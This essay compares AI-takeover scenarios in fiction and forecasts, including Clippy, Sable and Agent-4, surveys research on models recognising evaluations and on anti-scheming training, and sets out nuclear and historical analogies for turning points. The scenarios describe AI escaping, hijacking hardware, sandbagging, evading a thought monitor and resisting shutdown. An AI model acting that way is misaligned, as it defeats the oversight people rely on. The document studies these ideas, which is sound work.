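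Gwern's technical explanation is "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly works out the general rule behind them. Grokking is real, but researchers know it best from small networks learning tasks like modular arithmetic, so it is weak evidence that a large system could acquire a concept of itself overnight. The story also relies on luck, because its researchers expected this ability only from models at least a hundred times larger than their biggest.

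The new goal comes partly from fiction. HQU's training data include an old web page about Clippy, an AI that behaves well until it can turn on its makers and fill the world with paperclips. HQU is good at imitating characters, and its circumstances match Clippy's, so it assigns a 0.001 per cent probability to being Clippy. It also works out that an AI could get far more reward by controlling its own reward signal than by doing any task. It starts choosing actions Clippy would choose, takes those choices as further evidence that it is Clippy, and eventually breaks into a badly built website and copies itself there.

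Clippy takes over quickly because it doesn't know whether anyone has noticed its escape. If nobody has, hiding for years or decades would improve its chances, but if somebody has, its only copy could disappear at any moment. The researcher is still asleep, so a better-informed Clippy with the same abilities and goal would have taken over slowly.

Most of the later jump in ability comes from stolen hardware. The original run used 4,096 chips, each equivalent to at least eight ordinary devices, for a day. A week later, Clippy has half a billion hijacked devices to spare for research. That is about 15,000 times as many devices for seven times as long, or roughly 100,000 times the computation. Gwern puts this at about 1,000 times the largest previous training run.

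The story dismisses the question of consciousness with a joke. A long paragraph explains that Clippy isn't really conscious and only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", then adds, "(The deaths, however, are real.)"

### Sable

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book follows Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable never wakes up. Galvanic runs it on a batch of maths problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 GPUs and sharing what it learns across them. It thinks mostly in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of words, and produces more than a trillion of these lists. If each list counted as one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all.

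Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape and tested its safeguards on earlier models. As Sable accumulates ideas about how to think, its thoughts drift into what amounts to a new language, and the safeguard that should raise an alarm fails. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention. It also repeats certain thoughts while solving easier problems so that the next day's training will reinforce them.

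AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows that the plot can work without several of Sable's original features. The video channel's 40-minute retelling leaves out the long-term memory, the number-based thinking and the single mind spread over many machines. Its Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, like a scaled-up version of current systems. The channel made some of the cuts only for simplicity, but it also wanted to show that a dangerous scenario might not need a major breakthrough.

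Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately leave consciousness out of their scenario. They guess that a superintelligence probably wouldn't be conscious, and compare this to a robot arm working without blood. Their fictional AI, Sable, still turns against people. Its goals are an accidental product of training, and it has to escape Galvanic, the company that built it, to pursue them.

*Why did you pick this setup?* justifies the scenario's opening as "plausible and easy to write" and sketches others. In one, there is no breakthrough. AI spreads through the economy for years, and people patch each problem as it appears. The world still passes a decisive point, on an ordinary Tuesday and without anyone noticing, at which AI systems acting together could push humanity aside.

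*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Sable's rise was slowed down for the sake of the story, because going too quickly would have made it feel less believable. It says Galvanic could plausibly have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have let the book skip straight to superintelligence.

### Agent-4, and what the forecasts keep

*AI 2027* has no scene in which Agent-4 wakes up. Kokotajlo and colleagues trace Agent-4's goals to training that rewarded success more reliably than honesty, so it comes to treat its makers' rules as constraints to work around. In a footnote, they set aside whether their AI systems are sentient and invite readers to replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands". The jump when Agent-4 arrives is in research speed.

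| Machine | Jump in ability | Consciousness | New goals | Turn against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke's telephone network (1965) | Yes, once the exchanges are linked | The engineers think so | A newborn's urge to play | Harm without clear hostility |
| Colossus (1966) | Yes, beyond its design | Left open | No, it still wants to prevent war | Rules people in order to prevent war |
| Mike (1966) | Yes, as hardware is added | Yes | Company, jokes, then revolution | Only against Earth |
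| Skynet (1991) | Yes, learns at a geometric rate | Yes, at 2.14 a.m. | Survival | When its operators try to switch it off |
| Clippy (2022) | Yes, by luck, then stolen hardware | Treated as irrelevant | Controlling its own reward | To protect that reward |
| Sable (2025) | Yes, but the retelling needs less of one | Left out | By-products of training | To escape Galvanic's control |
| Agent-4 (2025) | Yes, in research speed | Set aside | By-products of training | To make its successor loyal to itself |

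The three forecasts keep the jump in ability, the unintended goals and the turn against people, but none of them requires the AI to be conscious. They also change when the turn happens. Skynet attacks as soon as its operators try to shut it down, whereas Sable and Agent-4 hide what they can do, so the people around them don't know that anything has happened.

### Did the forecasts get this from fiction?

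West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026), a blog post, traces present-day fears of AI to Clarke's story. It describes a trope in which any sufficiently complex system spontaneously becomes superintelligent and acquires a survival instinct and a need to dominate, and claims that rich and powerful people now believe it. Grba (2025) argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* that science fiction and technology exchange ideas, and that popular fiction can make a concept seem established whether or not it is valid. One of his examples is Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who helped develop the idea of a technological singularity.

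Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, the same year as Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", so the dates don't support a simple line of descent from Clarke. Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Clarke co-wrote, so the mathematics also influenced the fiction. *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, is the largest survey of the subject and covers 300 fictional and non-fictional works. It sorts their themes into four hopes, each paired with a fear, and one of the fears is that AI will rise up against us. The survey shows that this theme is common, but it can't show which authors took it from which.

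The stories might also resemble each other without copying. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* describes Skynet as fighting back because its operators want to kill it and it can't achieve its goals if it is dead. Safety researchers make the same argument about almost any system with goals. A screenwriter and a researcher could each arrive at it by asking what a machine would do when someone tried to switch it off.

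The features of a scenario that no argument supports are therefore the ones to check for borrowing from fiction. Clippy, like Skynet, becomes self-aware in the small hours, and Gwern's page lists stories by Ted Chiang and R. A. Lafferty beside its research papers. Gwern acknowledges the debt to fiction openly and with some affection. The debt is harder to find in *AI 2027*, where the suspicious memo and the committee vote look more like a political thriller than a robot uprising. That no machine wakes up in *AI 2027* is weak evidence either way, because forecasters who expect to be told they are writing science fiction have good reason to remove the part that sounds most like it.

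Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the charge that AI risk is science fiction in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*. They think readers should ignore fiction and examine the arguments, since novelists can't foresee the future but aren't reliably wrong either. Critics doubt that the pair's book follows this advice. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises it for offering vague theory, parables and a whole part about the fictional AI Sable where one would expect evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the first part of the book makes the argument and Sable only illustrates it. That is a fair defence of the story, and it means Sable shouldn't count as additional evidence.

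### Awareness as a percentage

Researchers can measure one kind of self-awareness in real AI systems, the ability to recognise that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time. People scored 92 per cent, and random guessing would score 50 per cent.

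Another measure is how often a model writes, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model did this in 58 per cent of scenarios run by the testing organisation Apollo Research, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, released less than two months earlier. Of the 2025 figures, this looks most like a jump. But in Anthropic's own automated audits, Sonnet 4.5 did so only about 13 per cent of the time. The rate depends on how artificial the test looks as well as on the model, so a single figure can't show when a model became aware.

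AI models' ability to recognize tests seems to increase gradually with size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues looked for internal signals that distinguish tests from ordinary use in 15 models, the largest about 260 times the size of the smallest. The signals were stronger in larger models and followed a smooth curve. However, all 15 were smaller than the leading commercial systems, and the signals may partly reflect the writing style of test questions.

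In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of these actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but the model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. Further experiments showed that believing it was being tested made it behave better, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

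None of these figures shows a sudden awakening like Skynet's at 2.14 a.m. on 29 August. A rising rate of test awareness can still produce a threshold for testers, because good behaviour is weak evidence of how a model acts when it doesn't think it is being watched. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of the model's alignment because it had seen so much of this awareness in an early version.

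## The atomic bomb as a model for AI turning points

Unlike the fictional Skynet, the atomic bomb was a real technology, developed within a few years. German chemists split uranium atoms in December 1938. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the United States tested a bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima with another three weeks later. Writers on AI draw analogies to nearly every stage of this history and to the Cold War that followed.

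### Which event supplies which part

In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner presents the physicist Leo Szilard's early warning about the atomic bomb as a precedent for people who see AGI coming before the government does. Herbert Anderson, who helped build the Chicago reactor, credits Szilard with inventing the chain reaction eight years before Fermi achieved one. In 1939 Szilard drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. The letter achieved little at first. Officials formed a committee, and Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale effort began only that December.

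Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the same years in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran one. Most people first heard of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Yudkowsky concludes that AGI will also arrive without an agreed warning signal. He admits that experts also said "fifty years" about technologies that were fifty years away, so his examples show that such forecasts are uninformative, not that AGI is close.

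Aschenbrenner models the state's takeover of AI development on the Manhattan Project and expects a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress spends trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. An intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030. He calls this a forecast rather than a recommendation, but he also argues that only a government could keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command such a weapon.

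The idea soon reached official bodies. *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that a commission that advises Congress on China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The White House later compared its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, to the original Manhattan Project. The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), a *Financial Times* column whose Arabic title means "AI is not the new Manhattan Project". The labs are still separate private companies, though Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true by 2028.

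Hiroshima serves as a model for the moment when everyone learns what AI can do. Garton Ash (2026) uses it in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* to ask what that turning point might look like. Aschenbrenner expects a "genuinely terrifying" demonstration to change minds in Washington, such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons.

Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, is a model for a rival's success that shocks a country and starts or speeds up a race without deciding who wins it. Within a year of the launch, the United States had founded NASA and increased its spending on science education. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that China had its Sputnik moment when Google's AlphaGo defeated top Go players. In 2025, Americans described the Chinese company DeepSeek as a Sputnik moment for the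 United States.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the nearest historical match for the committee vote in *AI 2027*. President Kennedy and a small group of advisers argued in secret for six days over whether to bomb the Soviet missile sites or blockade Cuba. They had incomplete intelligence and couldn't predict how the Soviets would react. But they could change their choice from day to day, and the crisis ended in a bargain in which the United States secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws on Cold War deterrence instead. It predicts that states will threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI, and warns that an American Manhattan Project for AI would invite such attacks.

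Twenty-eight years passed between Szilard's idea and the Cuban missile crisis. A scenario like *AI 2027* borrows the events of nuclear history but compresses the warning, threshold, government takeover and crisis into a single year.

### How a reactor crosses its threshold

Writers on AI use the nuclear reactor as their model of a threshold. Yudkowsky used it in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson.

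When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape, and some split other atoms, which release more neutrons. On average, k of the neutrons from each split atom go on to split another. Each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the last, so after n generations the reaction is kⁿ times its original size.

| k | After 10 generations | After 1,000 generations | After 10,000 generations |
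|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9994 | 0.994 times | 0.55 times | about 1/400 |
| 1 | the same | the same | the same |
| 1.0006 | 1.006 times | 1.8 times | about 400 times |

The top and bottom rows differ by only about a tenth of a per cent in k, but over 10,000 generations one reaction nearly dies out and the other grows 400-fold. A tiny, continuous change in k therefore reverses the outcome.

Fermi's reactor was a pile of graphite and uranium, and he had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With layer 57 in place, cadmium-covered rods held the reaction down by absorbing neutrons. On 2 December his team pulled out the last rod in steps, and after each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3.25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another foot and predicted that the radiation would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise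 of about 16,000 times.

The levelling off is useful for the comparison with AI because it let Fermi see the threshold approaching. A few uranium atoms are always splitting by themselves, and a pile with k below 1 multiplies this background by 1/(1 − k), which is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

AI research would behave like Fermi's pile only if three conditions held. The first is that AI supplies most of the research itself. While people still do much of it, they are like the atoms that split by themselves, and AI multiplies their work. The AI Futures Project interpreted METR's findings at Anthropic as a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, which corresponds to a k of about 0.4. The conversion is crude because nobody can count improvements as Fermi counted neutrons, but it shows how AI could greatly speed up research while the loop was still far from sustaining itself.

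A small change in k around the threshold would also hardly matter in AI unless the rounds of improvement were quick. In the pile, a doubling time of two minutes at k = 1.0006 implies about ten generations a second, or 10,000 generations in some 17 minutes. If an AI company took three months to build each new model, 10,000 generations would take 2,500 years. After ten generations, the difference between a k of 1.0006 and one of 0.9994 would be about 1 per cent. With rounds that slow, k would have to be well above 1 for rapid growth. At 1.5, ten generations multiply the starting level by 58.

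Some models of AI improving AI reach infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this can happen only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero, however fast the improvements grow. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can't shorten the rounds further. An AI agent might rewrite its own instructions in minutes, but a large training run takes weeks or months.

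Finally, k would have to stay above 1. The millionth uranium atom is as easy to split as the first, whereas research ideas can get harder to find. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his post that a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so he didn't expect a self-improving AI to grow as smoothly as the pile. A return on research slightly below 1 would only slow a software loop, but a pile with k below 1 and no background source dies down.

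A reader of the 2008 post pointed out that Fermi had a theory precise enough to predict the layer at which the pile would go critical, and asked where Yudkowsky's equivalent was. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the lack of such a theory for AI its main argument. The pile had almost none of the usual safety measures and stood under the stands of a university sports ground, but it was safe because Fermi understood it. He knew that raising k by another 0.65 per cent would make the pile explode, because the reaction would no longer depend on the small share of neutrons that atoms release late. Even good theories can miss something, as in the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, which had about three times its expected yield because one form of lithium turned out not to be inert.

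Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI developers understand their systems far less well than Fermi understood his bricks. This use of the comparison is better than the original because it doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. People can accidentally cross a threshold they don't understand even if they approach it slowly.

### How big a jump the bomb was

The research group AI Impacts looked for abrupt jumps in the history of technology, partly to judge how likely one is in AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 trends. For each, the group extended the past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, then calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a new record represented. It called a jump large if it represented more than 100 years of progress, and robust if the group judged it to be clearly outside any reasonable reading of the earlier trend.

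Ten events passed both tests, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph, and a ship about five times as heavy as any before it. Another five were robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 events departed from trends that were too noisy or too short to judge confidently. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump, but the group had chosen many of them because people suspected a jump, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. The AI trends in the sample were fairly smooth. In computer chess, one result stood out for being four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead.

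The atomic bomb was the most extreme case by one measure, explosive power per kilogram. Over about a thousand years, explosives rose from roughly half to twice the power of TNT per kilogram. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram. Grace counts fewer than two doublings in 1,100 years, followed by more than eleven at once. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years with a different starting trend.

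The jump seems to disappear when AI Impacts measures cost. In 2014 dollars, building another early atomic bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with development costs included, while TNT cost about $10,000 a ton. These figures are rough, and the TNT price excludes the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. Cost per ton also leaves out much of what alarmed people. American analysts estimated after the war that it would have taken 220 bombers with conventional bombs to do the damage that one did at Hiroshima.

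We can learn little from either measure about whether AI will have a threshold. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes the pile's sudden change at k = 1 from the jump in explosive power between TNT and the bomb. Ordinary explosives also rely on chain reactions. The jump came from the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, with no energy source in between. If bombs had improved steadily from the discovery of fission until 1945, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Grace sees no obvious equivalent of this gap in AI, which I find the most persuasive objection to using the bomb as evidence for a sudden takeoff.

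The bomb was also less sudden for the people making it. About 90 per cent of the project's money went on building factories and producing uranium and plutonium. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter argues that people who attribute the bomb's suddenness entirely to its physics overlook this work. The reactor first ran two years and eight months before Hiroshima. The bomb seemed sudden to the public because the government had kept the project secret, even from the vice-president.

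Grace's study includes a better model for an AI turning point. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but they made no difference to the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown did it, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Gradual improvement in aeroplanes had led to a sudden jump in the record. Similarly, AI could get a little better at research every month until a company no longer had to wait for people at any step. The company's progress could then jump, and someone watching the right trend could see this coming.

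### Four years with the only bombs

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In a discussion called *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a commenter suggests that the United States probably had a decisive advantage, enough to stop the Soviet programme, and didn't use that advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the bomb, favoured a preventive war.

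It isn't clear that the advantage was decisive. By one count that AI Impacts cites, the United States had built nine bombs by the end of its 1946 tests and had four left. The Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe and spies inside the Manhattan Project, and its first bomb closely copied the one used on Nagasaki. To use the advantage, American leaders would have had to start another war a few years after the last one.

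An AI lead might be easier to use than the American atomic monopoly was. A company can copy a finished system onto every chip it controls, while each bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium, and a misaligned AI might have none of the reluctance that held American leaders back. The monopoly is therefore weak evidence that an AI leader would fail to dominate. But it does show that a country with an enormous lead in one weapon must still produce it, deliver it and be willing to use it to gain control.

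In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan for international control to the United Nations. A new authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest, and no country could veto punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, in the same week that the first Soviet reactor went critical. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

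The Baruch Plan failed partly because of a dispute over who should make concessions first. This problem is smaller in *AI 2040* because neither government has superintelligence when they make their deal, and each can inspect the other's chips from the start. But the country that is ahead still gives up the chance to win.

Aschenbrenner bases his own model of international control on agreements that succeeded. He wants the leading democracies to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with countries that promise not to build their own, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for nuclear energy. That treaty took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. A scenario in which one lab decides everything within a year of its breakthrough leaves no time for such agreements, and nuclear history has no comparable single winner.

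### The bomb or electricity

The comparison is stronger when it concerns people's motives. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searches Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons physicists kept working on something they knew could wipe out humanity. He finds their reasons eerily similar to AI developers' arguments today, and concludes that people will very probably build superintelligence if it is possible. His argument applies whether takeoff is slow or fast.

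La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* (2026) compares two appeals by scientists. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues asked President Truman not to drop the bomb on cities without warning. Their petition got stuck in the chain of command and stayed secret until 1961. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies publicly asked the government to develop the technical means to slow down automated AI research. The analogy also appears in a bill to ban superintelligence by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who modelled its penalties, including 20 years in prison, on those for building nuclear weapons without permission.

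Money is a poorer basis for comparison because the result depends on how one adjusts for time. La Nación calculates that the AI industry spends the full cost of the Manhattan Project, about $36 billion in today's money, every 19 days. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* instead cites Aschenbrenner's figure for the project's peak annual spending, 0.4 per cent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year today. On that basis, the $660–725 billion that large American cloud and AI companies planned to invest in 2026 equals about seven peak years of the project.

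Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the atomic bomb project and the AI race polar opposites, because the American government started and ran the bomb project and controlled the technology afterwards, while private companies started the AI race and sell the results to anyone. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and lists electricity among the proposed alternatives.

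*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that if AGI is "intelligence on tap", it will be one ingredient in thousands of products, each of which also needs its own tools, infrastructure and knowledge. A government could then protect its military secrets without taking over the whole industry, as governments do with most military technology. The bomb is unusual because it has a single hard step, making the uranium or plutonium, that a state can guard. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent because few factories make them, and *AI 2040* relies on this.

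Electricity spread through American factories gradually, with no single turning point like the bombing of Hiroshima. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and just over half in 1919. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around the new motors. If AI spreads like that, the result will depend on the decisions of thousands of managers rather than on a single committee vote.

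But the electricity analogy leaves out the feedback loop of AI doing research on AI, and the reactor analogy assumes that this loop has a threshold. Either analogy can make a forecast vivid, but the forecast still needs an estimate of how strong the loop is and how long each round takes.

Comparing AI to the atomic bomb also gives readers a more appealing role than comparing it to the electrification of factories. Aschenbrenner ends his chapter with "See you in the desert, friends", an allusion to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. An AI researcher in San Francisco can imagine joining them there.

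## What historians say about turning points

Historians disagree about which events mattered, even though they, unlike scenario writers, know the outcome. Some think small accidents have changed the course of history. Others think accidents mostly affect when events happen and who is involved, while trade, population, technology and institutions determine the outcome.

### Cleopatra's nose

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal wrote that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, the whole face of the earth would have been different. A plainer Cleopatra would not have captivated Mark Antony, who would then not have lost the Battle of Actium and the Roman world with it. The historian J. B. Bury took "Cleopatra's Nose" as the title of a 1916 essay on chance, in which he described an accident as a collision between two independent chains of causes. Antony's infatuation and Rome's civil wars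 each had causes, but neither explains the other.

The novelist John Buchan quoted the critic Sainte-Beuve in a 1929 Cambridge lecture, according to the John Buchan Society's *The Causal and the Casual in History*. Sainte-Beuve thought history looks rational only from far away, where "every accident becomes a necessity".

E. H. Carr gave the best-known reply in *What Is History?* He accepts that accidents have results, and even rejects Marx's suggestion that they only speed events up or slow them down, but he denies that they belong in an explanation. He uses a road accident to show why. Jones, who has been drinking, drives a car with bad brakes round a blind corner and kills Robinson, who is crossing the road to buy cigarettes. Robinson would have lived if he hadn't smoked, but an inquiry will look at the drink, the brakes and the corner, because dealing with those could save other people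 and stopping pedestrians from smoking would not. In the same way, Carr argues, it makes no sense to say that generals lose battles because they fall in love with queens.

Carr's test sorts causes by how useful they are to know about. A cause that operates only once fails the test, even if it decided the outcome. This works for road safety but is less helpful to someone facing an event that can happen only once. Carr also called might-have-beens a parlour game, and the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper objected that a historian who won't consider the alternatives isn't interested in causes.

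### The Bastille as an event

Fernand Braudel, the leader of the French Annales school of social history, thought that even great battles and treaties mattered much less than geography, the economy and habits of mind, some of which hardly change in centuries. As Sewell recounts in *Logics of History*, he regarded the history of events as froth on the waves. Braudel's history of the Mediterranean in the age of Philip II begins with mountains, climate and sea routes, and reaches kings and battles only in its third part.

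William Sewell, an American historian, agrees that such structures govern most of social life, but he thinks they tend to change in bursts set off by events. In *Historical events as transformations of structures* (1996), he defines a historical event as a branching series of happenings that people at the time find remarkable and that changes structures for good. Most breaks in routine never become historical events. If two men fight in a bar, the bouncer throws one out and the evening goes on. But if one man is white and the other black, the fight might bring in the police, start a riot and ruin the mayor.

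Sewell's main case is the fall of the Bastille. On 11 July 1789, Louis XVI dismissed his popular minister Jacques Necker and began to surround Paris with troops. He seemed about to crush the National Assembly, which claimed to speak for the whole nation. On 14 July a crowd seized at least 30,000 muskets from the Invalides, a military building, then went to the Bastille for gunpowder. Nearly a hundred attackers died. Inside they found seven prisoners, four of them forgers. Jacques Godechot, the historian Sewell relies on most, thinks the Invalides was the decisive military action because it showed that the king's soldiers would not resist the Parisians.

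The Assembly first received the fall of the Bastille as "disastrous news" and feared that it would strengthen the king. But the king sent his troops away, recalled Necker, and on 17 July came to Paris and accepted its new city government. On 20 July a deputy proposed a motion against political violence, and others defended the attack on the Bastille as the people's rightful rising against despotism. Three days later, after another crowd had killed two more men, the Assembly had to explain why this was not also a rightful rising. That month "revolution", which had meant any great change in the affairs of a state, came to mean the people overthrowing a regime.

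The storming of the Bastille took an afternoon, but Sewell dates the event from 12 to 23 July. If the king had stayed firm and kept control of his army, the storming might have been remembered as a riot. Sewell adds that the dates depend on what a historian wants to explain. Someone studying the new citizen militia would choose different ones.

### Working definitions

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argues in *Time Matters* (2001) that nobody can identify a turning point until the new course has held for some time, because a change of direction and a temporary fluctuation look the same at first. *Turning points* (2008), a blog post on the philosophy of social science, makes the same point about a peaceful revolution that turns violent, where only later events can show whether the change was lasting. A reader's comment on Howl at Pluto's *On "turning points" and "critical junctures"* (2015)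 makes a related point useful to forecasters, that the upswing of a cycle, the steep middle of a process that will level off, and the start of exponential growth all look alike over a short period.

Political scientists use a narrower term, the critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define it as a fairly short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect an outcome than before or afterwards. "Fairly short" means short compared with how long the consequences last, so a decade could be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later.

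A juncture in this sense needn't produce change. If people seriously considered a different course and rejected it, the moment was still critical. A researcher who studies only crises that ended in upheaval will misjudge what causes upheaval, so Capoccia compared European democracies that survived the crises of the 1920s and 1930s with ones that collapsed. The definition also applies to one institution at a time, because a year that remakes a country's parties may leave its courts untouched.

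Capoccia and Kelemen exclude tipping points from their definition of critical junctures. When pressure builds for decades until something gives way, the collapse happens at a particular time, but the people present then had no special power over it.

Judging whether a choice mattered requires imagining the alternative, and it is easy to cheat by changing too many facts. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposes a minimal-rewrite rule, which is to change as few well-established facts as possible. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow uses this idea to measure how fragile an outcome was. On Rorotoko, a website where authors introduce their books, he describes looking for the smallest changes that might have prevented the rise of the West. That outcome was fragile if changing one fact is enough to prevent it, but not if one has to change two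 centuries of trade.

The rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because a change that is easy to describe may require other, larger changes. "The minister resigns" is three words, but the minister might have resigned only if they had been a different person in a different party.

### July 1914

The First World War is the standard test case because the assassination that triggered it nearly failed. On the morning of 28 June 1914, a conspirator in Sarajevo threw a bomb at Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and missed. The archduke later decided to visit the people it had wounded in hospital. Nobody told his driver about the new route, so he took a wrong turn and stopped to reverse near another conspirator, Gavrilo Princip. Princip shot the archduke and his wife. Five and a half weeks later, Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain were at war.

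Accounts of the First World War that stress structure start long before the assassination at Sarajevo, with two opposing alliances that were both rearming. In *War by Timetable* (1969), A. J. P. Taylor blamed military plans. Germany intended to beat France before Russia could field its army, so once Russia mobilised, German generals thought that every day of negotiation made defeat more likely. William Thompson, a political scientist, argued in *A Streetcar Named Sarajevo* (2003) that the great powers' rivalries had become so entangled that, without the assassination, some other incident would probably have started a war.

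Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) follows the choices that ministers, monarchs and generals made in several capitals, and treats the future as still open early in 1914. Lebow goes further and denies that another trigger for war was coming. Franz Ferdinand had opposed war with Serbia because he feared it would lead to war with Russia, so his murder gave Vienna's war party a reason to fight and removed its most powerful opponent. A border incident would not have done both. Lebow also thinks the danger would have faded by about 1917, when Russia's rearmament would have made the German war plan unworkable and Germany might have adopted a more defensive one.

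But some German generals wanted war soon because they expected their chances to get worse, so a closing window could instead have made them readier to use the next incident.

By July 1914 the European powers had come through four serious crises since 1905, two over Morocco and two in the Balkans, without a general war. These near misses, the kind Capoccia and Kelemen want researchers to count, show that the alliances and timetables didn't produce a war every time. Suppose, for illustration, that each crisis had a one-in-five chance of ending in a general war. The chance of getting through all five, including the one in July 1914, would be about 33 per cent. A war at some point would then have been likely, but a war over the Sarajevo assassination in particular would not. Historians who stress long-term causes and those who stress chance would both be partly right.

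How much the wrong turn mattered therefore depends on how one describes the outcome. If the outcome is "a great European war before 1925", the driver's mistake may have changed little. If it is the war as it happened, including who died in it, the Russian Revolution and the peace of 1919, the mistake could have changed nearly everything. Braudel and Bury can disagree about the mistake's importance without either getting a fact wrong.

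### The take-off that slowed down

The economist W. W. Rostow used "take-off" decades before AI writers did, to mean the moment when a country's economy begins to grow by itself. *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) dates Britain's take-off to 1783–1802. Rostow thought that during a take-off, investment rises from 5 per cent of national income or less to over 10 per cent, and a few fast-growing industries drive growth in the rest. Howl at Pluto quotes the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who borrowed the term and wrote that in the 1780s the statistics took a "sudden, sharp, almost vertical turn upwards".

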